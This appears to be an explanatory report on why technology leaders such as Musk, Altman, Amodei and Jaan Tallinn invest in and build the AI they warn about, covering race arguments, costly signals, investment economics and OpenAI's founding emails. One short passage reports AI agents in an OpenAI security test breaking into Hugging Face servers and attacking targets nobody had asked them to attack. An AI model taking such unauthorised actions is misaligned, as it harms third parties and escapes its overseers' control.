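# Why technology leaders invest in the AI they warn about

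## Leaders who build AI and warn about it: the explanations on offer

eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* reports that Musk registered X.AI in Nevada on March 9, 2023, and signed an open letter about AI a few weeks later. The letter cited "profound risks to society and humanity" and asked developers to pause work on powerful AI systems for six months. Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* reports that the company's filing listed Musk as sole director and authorized the sale of 100 million shares. It also reports that Musk said in a television interview from the same weeks that AI had a "non-trivial" potential for "civilization destruction".

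Other leaders have done much the same. In *Machine Intelligence*, a pair of blog posts, Sam Altman (2015) called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June he told a conference that AI would most likely end the world, but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime (Galef, 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*). Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, took the remark to be at least partly a joke. Altman went on to co-found OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which he now runs. Dario Amodei, whom Altman thanked for reading drafts of the posts, runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic. As Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked the whole industry to slow down.

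People with a large stake in AI, whether in shares, salary, power or reputation, tell the public that it may end in catastrophe, and keep building it. Firms in other industries have usually played down the dangers of their products. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) recalls that US cigarette executives met in New York in December 1953, when scientific findings threatened to bring regulation, and agreed to call for more research. AI companies instead talk at length about the future dangers of their own product, though some executives, such as Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, call the alarm excessive.

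### Frontier labs and what they warn about

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Musk's xAI. Training these models takes enormous computing power, and most labs pay for it with money from outside investors. Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and xAI raised $20 billion in a single funding round, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Google DeepMind gets its money from its parent company, Alphabet. Chipmakers and cloud companies supply the labs with computing power, so they profit when the labs grow.

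An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Altman's 2015 posts explain that a failure of alignment could become an existential risk if a very capable system pursued some other goal that used resources people depend on, even if it didn't hate people. Another route is misuse, in which a person or state uses a capable system to make a weapon. ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) found no consensus among experts on how likely any of these scenarios is.

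### Seven explanations

According to the race argument, someone will build powerful AI anyway, so careful people should build it first or alongside the others. Altman made this case to the podcaster Theo Von in 2025, saying that if OpenAI does not move quickly, someone else will (Fortune, 2025). A leader who builds mainly for this reason should welcome a limit that binds everyone, since it would remove the reason to hurry. That leader should lobby for such a limit, accept inspection, and slow down when rivals do. Citing the race while resisting every measure that would end it would be evidence against this explanation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, made a similar complaint about an earlier essay by Amodei. In Mowshowitz's reading, Amodei warned of the danger, declared that others would go ahead regardless, and ruled out any response that required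 great sacrifice.

Another reason to build AI is to influence the industry from inside. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how this is supposed to work at Anthropic, and calls it the "Race to the Top". The company adopts a responsible practice, and Amodei asks job candidates who chose Anthropic because of it to tell the firms they turned down. Those firms then take an interest in the practice. If influence is the main motive, it should be possible to show which rivals copied which practices and when, and the leader should change course if the copying stops. Growth is not evidence either way, since someone who wanted influence and someone who only wanted money would both want their company to be ahead. Amodei says the method works better for the company in the lead, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field.

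Another explanation is that leaders believe the benefits of AI outweigh the risks. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes of a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. This belief is a much stronger reason to build AI at some point than to build it fast. Suppose a year's delay forgoes benefits worth B and lowers the chance of a catastrophe by p, and the catastrophe would destroy value L. Delay is worthwhile whenever p × L is larger than B, and if L is the whole human future, a small p is enough. A leader moved mainly by the benefits should therefore accept delays that improve safety, and should be able to say what evidence would make them stop. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But Amodei also rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might build it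 first, which is the race argument again.

Money and status are simpler explanations. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but thinks it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because it did not lead him to delay the share listing. If Karpf is right, warnings should get vaguer where they would cost revenue, and commitments should lapse once they start to constrain the company. Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead, a claim people can check. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that Amodei took part in a debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Money from an AI company therefore cannot explain why he believed in those dangers then, though it could explain why he builds AI now.

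A more cynical explanation is that warnings about AI help sell it. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that investors who pay for the most powerful technology in history want to hear that it is powerful, and few descriptions sound more powerful than "could end civilization". John Thickstun of Cornell University told the Hindustan Times, for *When AI companies sell models and fear, read between the lines*, that OpenAI has run such a campaign since 2019 to gain investment and privileged regulatory status. If this explanation is right, warnings should focus on what a model can do rather than what it does badly, and they should cluster around product launches and funding rounds. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) gives an example that fits: OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document that describes a model's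 training and failures, includes an alarming episode but omits the prompts and interventions of the people involved. A warning that drives customers away would be evidence against this explanation.

Alexander answers the publicity explanation with a survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10% or more. People clearly reach this belief without owning shares in a lab. We cannot learn from the survey why a given executive repeats it in public shortly before a share listing.

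Warnings can also help established firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage, which is called regulatory capture. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, described the calls for caution as a "moat" against smaller competitors. The test is whom a proposed rule would hurt. A leader seeking an advantage will back rules that the company already meets, which Karpf accuses Anthropic of doing. Such a leader will also prefer inspectors the company can choose, a charge that Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's AI testing center, made against both Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that included speed limits on AI development, which would bind Anthropic at least as tightly as a small rival. Support for such limits is hard to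 explain as capture, provided they survive the drafting of an actual bill.

The last explanation is that warnings provide legal or reputational cover. A company that has warned about a danger can say afterwards that it hid nothing, and meanwhile it looks like the responsible one. If this explanation is right, we should expect broad wording, warnings that follow an embarrassing incident, and safety work that outsiders can see. The best evidence is what the company does in private, which usually becomes public through former employees, leaked documents, court cases or outside inspectors. When reporters asked OpenAI about its motives, a spokesperson pointed out that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause does set a company back, but an announced pause is consistent with either wanting cover or being afraid.

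All seven explanations can be true of the same person. Amodei's two essays contain the first three, and an executive who believes everything in them may also own shares, enjoy the attention and prefer rules that suit the company. It is therefore more useful to examine decisions where these motives conflict than to look for a single true motive. For example, when a launch would earn money but add to the danger, one can see which motive the executive acted on.

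### Costly signals

A costly signal is a statement or act that an insincere person would avoid because it costs too much. The economist Michael Spence modeled this for hiring in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer cannot see how good an applicant is. Weaker applicants produce work worth 1 and stronger ones produce work worth 2. Reaching a level y of education costs a weaker applicant y and a stronger one y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some level y\* and 1 to everybody else. A weaker applicant will not get that much education if 1 > 2 − y\*, which means y\* is above 1. A stronger applicant will if 2 − y\*/2 > 1, which means y\* is below 2. So when y\* is between 1 and 2, only the stronger applicants reach it, and the employer can tell the two groups apart. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn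 nothing from it.

As with the applicants, the public cannot distinguish sincere leaders from insincere ones by a warning that either could give without sacrificing anything. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) argues that AI developers' declarations of ethical commitment signal intent only when they reliably accompany ethical conduct. Musk's public response to Amodei's September essay, "Dario is right", required no sacrifice because it committed xAI to nothing.

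Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, although refusing could have cost him about $2 million in equity. Someone who was only pretending to worry would have had little reason to take that risk.

Companies can also send costly signals, which CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, divides into four kinds. A public promise ties the sender's hands, because breaking it would do damage. Sunk costs, such as building a testing facility, come at the start. Installment costs, such as continuing verification, are spread over time. Reducible costs, such as investment in models that are easier to interpret, also come at the start, but the sender can recoup them later. Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's, is closest to the installment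 kind. Its value as a signal depends on whether Anthropic can dismiss the evaluators when they become inconvenient.

All this has a limit, which is especially serious in AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest argue that if the prize is large enough, an aggressive state will accept the losses that come with looking restrained, wait until it has the advantage, and then break its word. The same reasoning applies to a company whose leaders expect it to become one of the most valuable in history, since a few months of lost sales may be a small sacrifice for gaining trust. Patell and Guest add that intentions change, especially when great power comes within reach. An honest warning from 2013 or 2015 is therefore good evidence about the person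 at the time, but weaker evidence about the same person once they run a frontier lab.

### Motive, truth and effect

Even if we knew why a leader warns about AI, we would not know whether the warning is true, because the danger depends on how AI systems behave and what people do with them. Serazio grants that a warning can be advertising even when the risks are real. A sincere warning can also be mistaken. Motive matters when the leader's word is the only evidence, since a listener should then give it less weight and look for other evidence.

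OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a security test in July 2026. Thickstun called the disclosure primarily a public relations story. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, treated the incident as a serious warning because the AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Suspecting OpenAI of seeking publicity, or Amodei of enjoying a rival's trouble, does not help establish what the agents did. That requires the records of the test, including which safeguards people had switched off beforehand.

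The effects of what leaders say and do are separate from their motives, and even a sincere warning can do harm. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue in *Views on AI aren't binary* that well-meaning academics who talk about existential risk can unintentionally promote corporate interests, and some critics add that such talk draws attention away from harms AI does now. Kokotajlo, who thinks the danger is very real, complained in September 2026 that the companies' talk was dissipating the political will to act on it. Conversely, a company might let in outside inspectors purely for publicity, and they might still find a dangerous fault.

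A reader can separate these matters in any particular case by asking four questions. What did the leader say, and to whom? What was the leader's stake at the time? What did the leader lose by giving the warning, in money, sales, position or freedom to act? What changed afterwards in how anyone built or released AI?

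## Jaan Tallinn: investing in AI companies to influence them

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, helped write the file-sharing program Kazaa and then Skype, the internet telephone service that eBay bought in 2005 for $2.6 billion. He used his Skype money to invest in start-ups, including Anthropic and DeepMind, the London lab that Google bought in 2014. He invested in both AI companies because he was afraid of what they might build. Unlike Altman, Amodei or Musk, he has never run a frontier lab.

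In 2007 or 2008 Tallinn came across the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who argues that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Tallinn recalled in 2026 on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, Manifold, that he wrote software to put the essays in order, found that Yudkowsky was writing faster than he could read, and emailed him. They talked for four hours at a San Francisco airport restaurant in March 2009, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). Tallinn had been a skeptic until then. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn?* reports that in 2020 he gave humanity a one-in-six chance of not surviving the century, an estimate that drew on the work of Toby Ord at Oxford.

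Tallinn's investment fund joined DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. He also sat on its board. He met Amodei through MIRI, and the two talked regularly while Amodei worked at OpenAI. Tallinn offered to support OpenAI's safety research but never put money into the company. When he heard that Amodei was leaving to start a new company, he contacted him immediately, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. He invested again in 2022. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*, citing estimates by Forbes, puts his total investment in Anthropic at about $60 million.

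Tallinn may not have expected to get back the money he invested in Anthropic in 2021. People familiar with the investment told CNBC that he did not think the company would be profitable, according to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*. The sources are anonymous, but their account is plausible because Anthropic had not yet released its chatbot, Claude, and Tallinn had been worrying about AI for over a decade.

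### Displacing money or adding it

Tallinn told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". The shares he buys cannot go to a purely commercial investor. If the company would have raised the same sum without him, his investment does not speed up its research, but it gives the company an owner who worries about catastrophe and may press for caution.

This only works if the round would have filled without him. Suppose a company seeks $100 million and Tallinn offers $20 million. If other investors offer $150 million, the company takes $80 million from them instead of $100 million, so he displaces $20 million. If they offer only $80 million, he displaces nothing and AI development gets an extra $20 million. If they offer $90 million, he displaces $10 million and adds $10 million. An investor rarely knows in advance how much others will offer, so he has to estimate the odds.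 With a 70% chance of $150 million and a 30% chance of $80 million, Tallinn should expect to add 0.3 × $20 million, or $6 million, to AI development.

Tallinn thinks his investment in Anthropic almost entirely displaced money that others would have invested. In an online exchange with critics, he wrote that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that in most alternative histories venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start, perhaps at a higher share price. As he understands it, the founders chose investors like him because they didn't want the profit motive to shape their early strategy. But Anj Midha, another early backer and a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said in 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026) that 21 of 22 venture capitalists turned the company down. These refusals don't prove that Tallinn's money increased Anthropic's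 total funding, because one willing investor with enough money can fill a round. If they date from 2021, though, it's hard to be as confident as Tallinn is that other investors would have replaced him.

The example also leaves out several effects, most of which count against Tallinn. He led the round, and a respected lead investor attracts others. If $30 million of the other offers depended on his taking part, a round that looked full might have fallen short without him. Investors he displaces also keep their money and may put it into a rival lab. Investors known for caring about safety also give a company more than money. Tallinn concedes that pointing to such investors may have helped Anthropic recruit its first employees, though he isn't sure.

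Another difficulty is that several people can reason as he did. Imagine five safety-minded investors who each offer $20 million to a company seeking $100 million, while venture capitalists offer $60 million. Each of the five can truthfully say that the round would fill without them, since the remaining offers come to $140 million. If all five stayed out, however, the company would raise only $60 million, so together they add $40 million to AI development even though none of them adds anything individually. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who shared many of Tallinn's concerns, also took part in Anthropic's first round. Tallinn has accepted this criticism as fair and noted that his policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety tends to coincide with Moskovitz's. He still doubts that the world would be better if he had declined to invest.

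Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans, and he thought that owning shares would bias him in its favor. Tallinn says that he also hesitated over signaling approval, and that he discussed it with Yudkowsky at the time.

### What a shareholder can do

Taking the place of an indifferent investor makes a company safer only if the new investor does something the other would not have done. An early investor can influence the company through a seat on the board, which brings a vote on major decisions, such as who runs the company, and a legal duty to act in the company's interest. A board observer can attend meetings and read the board's papers but cannot vote. An investor can also push for a particular person to become a director, or call the chief executive, who is more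 likely to answer an early backer than a stranger.

Tallinn used a board seat at DeepMind but turned one down at Anthropic because he saw a conflict of interest with his work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI companies. He argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, because he thought Muehlhauser would represent his worries. In the 2026 interview, Hsu suggested that Tallinn has a permanent observer seat at Anthropic, but Tallinn did not confirm this.

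Tallinn has relied most on personal access. CzechCrunch quotes him as saying that he invests in AI companies simply to be there and talk to people. He has known Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, since about 2011, and says he gets on well with the people leading the top companies. By contrast, he never invested in Altman's company, and when he spoke to Manifold he had not talked to Altman for about two years. Access lets an investor make an argument to the executive who decides, but the executive can still decide otherwise. Tallinn said in the interview that he does not think he can make a company do something it does not want to do.

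### "Plan A failed"

The March 2023 pause letter that Musk signed came from the Future of Life Institute. Neither Anthropic nor the other AI labs Tallinn had funded signed it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Semafor that the company has a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn was disappointed. "Plan A failed," he said that April, complaining that people who were worried in private avoided any public step that would address the problem.

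Tallinn considered Anthropic far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, and said it could have released Claude much earlier but had waited because of safety concerns. He still thought his plan to influence AI companies by investing in them had failed, because the labs were now advancing too fast for even conscientious companies to keep AI under control. He was not sure that Anthropic, or anyone, should be building such systems.

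Tallinn had seen this problem when he invested. He told Semafor that a lab focused on safety was welcome, but that founding one was also "proliferation", because another competitor might speed up the race. In the 2026 interview, he explained that Hassabis had once planned to build a comfortable lead, then stop at some point and use the lead to make AI safer. A company can do that only while its rivals are far behind. After OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI entered the field, and people and ideas moved among them, no lab was far enough ahead, and one that slowed down alone would have dropped out of the race. Tallinn had put money into DeepMind, whose plan needed a long lead, and then into Anthropic, which helped make such a lead harder to keep. His share of the blame is small if Anthropic would have existed without him, so this objection also depends on whether the 2021 round would have filled without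 his money.

After 2023 Tallinn put more of his hope in governments. He told Semafor that they should cap the computing power developers may use to train new models. Such a cap would probably reduce the value of his Anthropic shares, so his position is hard to explain by financial interest. The evidence would be stronger if the cap had been close to becoming law, because an investor risks little by supporting a rule that is unlikely to pass. By 2026 he had concluded that talking to legislators had made little progress with the US administration, and he was trying to build public demand for rules instead.

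Tallinn also offered a reason for executives' warnings that concerns their researchers rather than investors or regulators. Many talented researchers take the danger seriously, he said, so a leader who acknowledges it has more authority with the team, and one who dismisses it has trouble hiring. As partial evidence, he cited the billions that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spent to attract researchers. He still believes that many of the leaders are sincere. If he is right about hiring, a warning can help a lab recruit, which makes it weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems.

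### A smaller voice in a larger company

Tallinn's influence at Anthropic has shrunk as the company has grown, partly because of dilution. When a company issues new shares to raise money, existing owners who buy none hold a smaller fraction of it. A 10% stake falls to 8% if the new shares make up a fifth of the enlarged total, and to about 1.1% after ten such rounds. Tallinn's original stake is not public. He said in 2025 that several rounds had heavily diluted his fund's holding, according to Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025). Forbes now estimates the holding at 1.15%.

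Tallinn's wealth, by contrast, grew. Äripäev reports that the 2021 round valued Anthropic at $623 million, so 1% of the company was then worth about $6 million. At the price of the November 2026 share offering, the Forbes estimate implies that 1% was worth about $13.6 billion. Tallinn's stake came to $15.6 billion, about 260 times what he had paid. An investor who wants influence gets the most for each dollar early, when the company has few owners but also few powerful products to be careful with. By the time the company's decisions matter to the whole world, the investor is very rich, but other shareholders can easily outvote them.

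Tallinn described this on Manifold in April 2026, when Hsu asked whether he had helped persuade Anthropic to delay the release of Claude Mythos, its most capable model at the time. He said he had not, at least not directly. As the company's board had grown, he said, each individual stakeholder had "less and less voice", and events moved so fast that it was hard to follow them without living nearby. He nevertheless called the delay the first serious counterexample to his view that AI companies will not regulate themselves. The delay is some evidence that backing a company with cautious founders can lead to a cautious decision years later without pressure from the investor. But it supports choosing founders well, whereas Tallinn had hoped to steer the companies.

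### Whether the profits pay for safety

The other defense of Tallinn's investments is that he gives the money away. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020), he publicly committed to donations through 2024. For 2024, he promised the value of 20,000 units of the cryptocurrency ether at its lowest price that year, which came to $42 million. Tallinn (2025) reported in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that his donations funded $51 million in grants. He also finances grant rounds in which recommenders estimate how much good additional money would do at each organization. The recommendations in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) add up to about $34 million. According to CzechCrunch, he has given about $150 million so far for work on AI safety, biological threats and other existential risks. That is roughly a hundredth of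 what his Anthropic shares were worth at the offering price.

The defense is strongest if Tallinn only displaced other investors. In that case, AI development went ahead as it would have anyway, and profits that venture capitalists would have kept can go to safety research. If his money added to total investment, the research has to make up for any harm the extra development does. Either way, safety research could gain a very large sum. Tallinn and Hsu agreed that the world spends at most $1 billion a year on AI safety, compared with about $1 trillion on AI infrastructure. Selling the whole stake at the offering price would cover that safety spending for about 15 years, before tax.

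Tallinn adds that his shares are worth most when AI advances quickly, which is also when safety work most needs money. That makes them a kind of hedge, though they may pay out too late. He has long complained that he cannot easily turn his holdings into cash, and he admits that his policy works badly if dangerous AI arrives very soon. He expects dangerous AI will probably take years rather than decades to arrive.

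Funding AI safety can also do harm. Tallinn acknowledged in the 2026 interview that much of the technical research on AI safety has helped companies build more capable models, and said he is much more certain that his grants have an effect than that the effect is good. When someone asked Dai whether he regretted missing a return of several hundred times his money, he said he did not, partly because he finds it hard to identify people and projects he can trust not to make matters worse.

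In September 2026, Äripäev's *Rikaste TOPi võitjal peitub portfellis teisigi suurte äride investeeringuid* (2026) ranked Tallinn first on the newspaper's rich list, with an estimated fortune of €10.3 billion. The newspaper had estimated his fortune at €474 million in 2024, before it counted his Anthropic shares. As of late November he had not announced what he would do with the gains, and he could not yet sell because early shareholders must hold their shares for some months after the listing. Once he can sell, his two reasons for investing will conflict, because every share he sells to pay for safety research will reduce his remaining influence in the company.

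## Elon Musk, Sam Altman and OpenAI: building AI because others would

Like Tallinn, Elon Musk invested in DeepMind before Google bought it. Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, told a television interviewer in June 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on AI rather than to make a return. That October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably the biggest threat to humanity's existence. He compared developing it to summoning a demon and said he was inclined to favor regulatory oversight. In January 2015 he gave $10 million for safety research to the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had helped found.

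Musk received no shares in return for the gift, and fear explains his conduct up to that point well enough. In December 2015, he and Altman launched OpenAI, a nonprofit lab that would try to build the technology he had been warning about. Musk testified in 2026 that he had wanted to counterbalance Google and keep AI free from the pressure to make profits, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake*. He also testified that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, never spoke to him again after Musk recruited the researcher Ilya Sutskever from Google, The Decoder reports.

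### What the founders told each other

Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made many of the founders' emails public. These emails are better evidence of motive than their testimony in court, because the founders did not expect the public to read them.

Altman wrote to Musk on May 25, 2015, about three months after publishing his blog posts on superhuman AI. He said he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would be paid like employees of a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

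A month later Altman sent a fuller plan. Safety would be "a first-class requirement", and five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use the technology when it was not obvious what would be good for the world. He also proposed holding back a letter calling for regulation until the lab was under way, and offered to leave Musk's name off it. Musk agreed to everything. Both men had already called for regulation in public, but they evidently thought the lab was more urgent.

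In November, Altman planned to write bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone could release technology that might endanger humanity. Musk replied that he thought an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be a better structure. He also objected to announcing $100 million in funding, which he said would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. By OpenAI's count, the nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else.

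OpenAI was competing with DeepMind for staff from the day it launched. Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, and he asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk told Greg Brockman, another co-founder, to spend whatever it took on talent. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

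The name OpenAI suggested that the lab would share its work. In January 2016, an acquaintance warned Musk that publishing powerful AI could make the world less safe. Sutskever replied to his co-founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He explained that "open" meant everyone should benefit from the results, and that sharing the science was useful in the meantime for recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". Ten years later, Musk argued in court that he had given money on condition that OpenAI be open source.

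### The race argument, premise by premise

Altman's first email contains the race argument in two sentences. Spelled out, it needs five premises:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not the new lab tries to.
2. How things turn out depends on who builds it first.
3. The new lab would be more careful than the company it beats.
4. The new lab has a real chance of coming first.
5. Its entry does not add more danger than its care removes.

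It is plausible that someone will eventually build powerful AI. Sutskever argued in July 2017 that the oldest and simplest ideas about neural networks had been right and had only needed faster hardware. If so, nobody could keep the field closed for long. But the founders' reasoning also required that powerful AI would arrive about as soon without them, and the emails give much less support for that. As late as January 2018, Musk believed that every lab except Google was heading for irrelevance. If only one company was close, its government could have regulated it, or its owners could have slowed it down, more easily than anyone can now slow down half a dozen. The belief that others will build AI also tends to make itself true, because each lab founded for that reason becomes another competitor for the next founder to cite.

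Who builds a very capable AI system first matters a great deal if the danger is that its owner will use it to seize power, which is the fear the founders mostly discussed in their emails. If the danger is that nobody will be able to control the system, a well-meaning owner helps only to the extent that they take effective precautions. Brockman made this point to Musk in 2018, writing that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies."

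OpenAI's claim to be more careful was weaker than it looked, because DeepMind's leaders also recognized the danger. Tallinn recalled that Hassabis had his own plan for making AI safer. Musk could answer that Google owned DeepMind and that Page, in Musk's view, did not take safety seriously. It was reasonable to worry about who would have the final say. OpenAI's remedy was a nonprofit board, and the lab's safety would depend on whether the board could resist commercial pressure once the technology became valuable.

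Musk's estimates show how hard it is to judge a lab's chance of coming first. In February 2016 he guessed that DeepMind's chance of building a general AI within two or three years was probably above 10%. In December 2018, after leaving OpenAI, he put its chance of mattering next to DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%." unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. OpenAI did then raise far more money, and four years later it released ChatGPT and Google was trying to catch up.

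Founding a careful lab can also increase the danger by speeding up the race. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20% without the new lab, and that the lab has a 25% chance of building advanced AI first and would halve the risk if it did. The total risk is then 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 10%, or 17.5%, so founding the lab removes 2.5 percentage points. But if its entry also makes every lab hurry, including the careful one, and this adds 3 points whoever wins, the total becomes 0.75 × 23% + 0.25 × 13%, or 20.5%. That is half a point higher than if the lab had not been founded.

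In general, the lab helps only if the risk it adds through speed is smaller than its chance of winning multiplied by the risk it would remove by winning. With these numbers, the limit is 2.5 points. For a lab with a 10% chance of winning, it would be 1 point. If the lab's success draws in another company that is no more careful than the incumbents, reduces only their chances of winning and adds another 3 points of risk, the total risk rises to 23.5%.

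The case for founding a careful lab therefore depends on how much the lab speeds up AI development, which founders seldom estimate. OpenAI's founders wrote a great deal about going faster. Musk wanted the staff to have "a high sense of urgency". Sutskever's 2017 plan was to increase the lab's processors from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible, have the best results in the field every year and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". Brockman told Musk that the lab was unwilling to destroy the world in a close race, but he did not estimate how much closer the lab was making the race.

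There are signs that OpenAI sped up other AI companies, though nobody can know for certain how the decade would have gone without it. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. Two later frontier labs also grew partly out of OpenAI. Former employees founded Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI after falling out with his OpenAI co-founders. But Google's researchers had already invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, so something like ChatGPT would probably have come anyway, perhaps a few years later. OpenAI has also argued that releasing weaker systems early gives society time to adapt. If that is right, some of the added speed is harmless or even useful, and the example's figure of 3 points is too high.

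### Who would control OpenAI

Within two years, the founders had come to fear one another as they feared Google. In 2017 they concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, more than donors were likely to give. In a post titled *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, OpenAI (2024) published emails and messages from the negotiations that followed. OpenAI chose them as a party to the lawsuit, so they favor its side, though some passages help Musk.

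According to Brockman's notes of a July 2017 meeting, Musk said that a nonprofit had been right at the start but might not be any more. In August, an OpenAI program beat top professionals at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk called this "the triggering event" for the next step. Shivon Zilis, a go-between, reported that Musk was fairly firm about owning between 50% and 60% of the planned for-profit company. On September 15, his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social aim, for this plan. According to OpenAI, Musk said on a call that he did not care about the shares for himself but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars.

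OpenAI describes this as a demand for "absolute control". Musk's mid-September email is more moderate. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", and he imagined a board of 12 to 16 people on which his influence would be about 25%. According to PBS, he similarly said in court that new investors would have diluted his majority and his four out of seven board seats.

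Sutskever and Brockman came close to accepting. On September 20 they wrote to Musk and Altman that they had made a mistake. Musk had said he did not want to control the final AI, they wrote, but he had shown during the talks that control was extremely important to him, and they feared he would keep it once the company was close to succeeding. OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", so they thought it made no sense to set up a structure in which Musk could become the dictator. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as people in all areas.) A promise to give up control later did not remove this risk, because Musk would decide whether to keep it.

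In the same email, they told Altman they did not understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive and said his reasons had kept changing. "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" they asked, and they wanted to know how it connected to his political goals. They also acknowledged that they had let the prospect of financial gain within two or three years guide their decisions, which was why they had not pressed Musk about control. People rarely admit this while a deal is still open. The exchange suggests that none of the four had a single motive.

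Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough. They could start something of their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would not give more money until they committed to staying. Otherwise, he said, he was "a fool who is essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup." This helps his later case because it shows that he clearly objected at the time to other people turning his donations into a business. Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

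In January 2018 Musk told his co-founders that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". OpenAI says that he proposed folding it into Tesla, with an initial budget of $1 billion. Tesla was a listed company, and Sutskever and Brockman had already said that its duty to shareholders conflicted with OpenAI's mission. The staff did not want to move to Tesla, and in February Musk resigned as co-chair, saying he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla.

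OpenAI announced a for-profit arm in March 2019. The nonprofit would govern it, and investors' returns would be capped at a fixed multiple of their investment, which was 100 times for the first investors. OpenAI sent Musk the announcement in advance, and by its account he asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest in the new arm. It also says he declined several offers of shares. Turning down shares in a company he later sued is some evidence that he was not seeking money from OpenAI itself. It is weak evidence about whether he wanted power, since a minority holding would have given him very little.

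### A pause letter and a new lab

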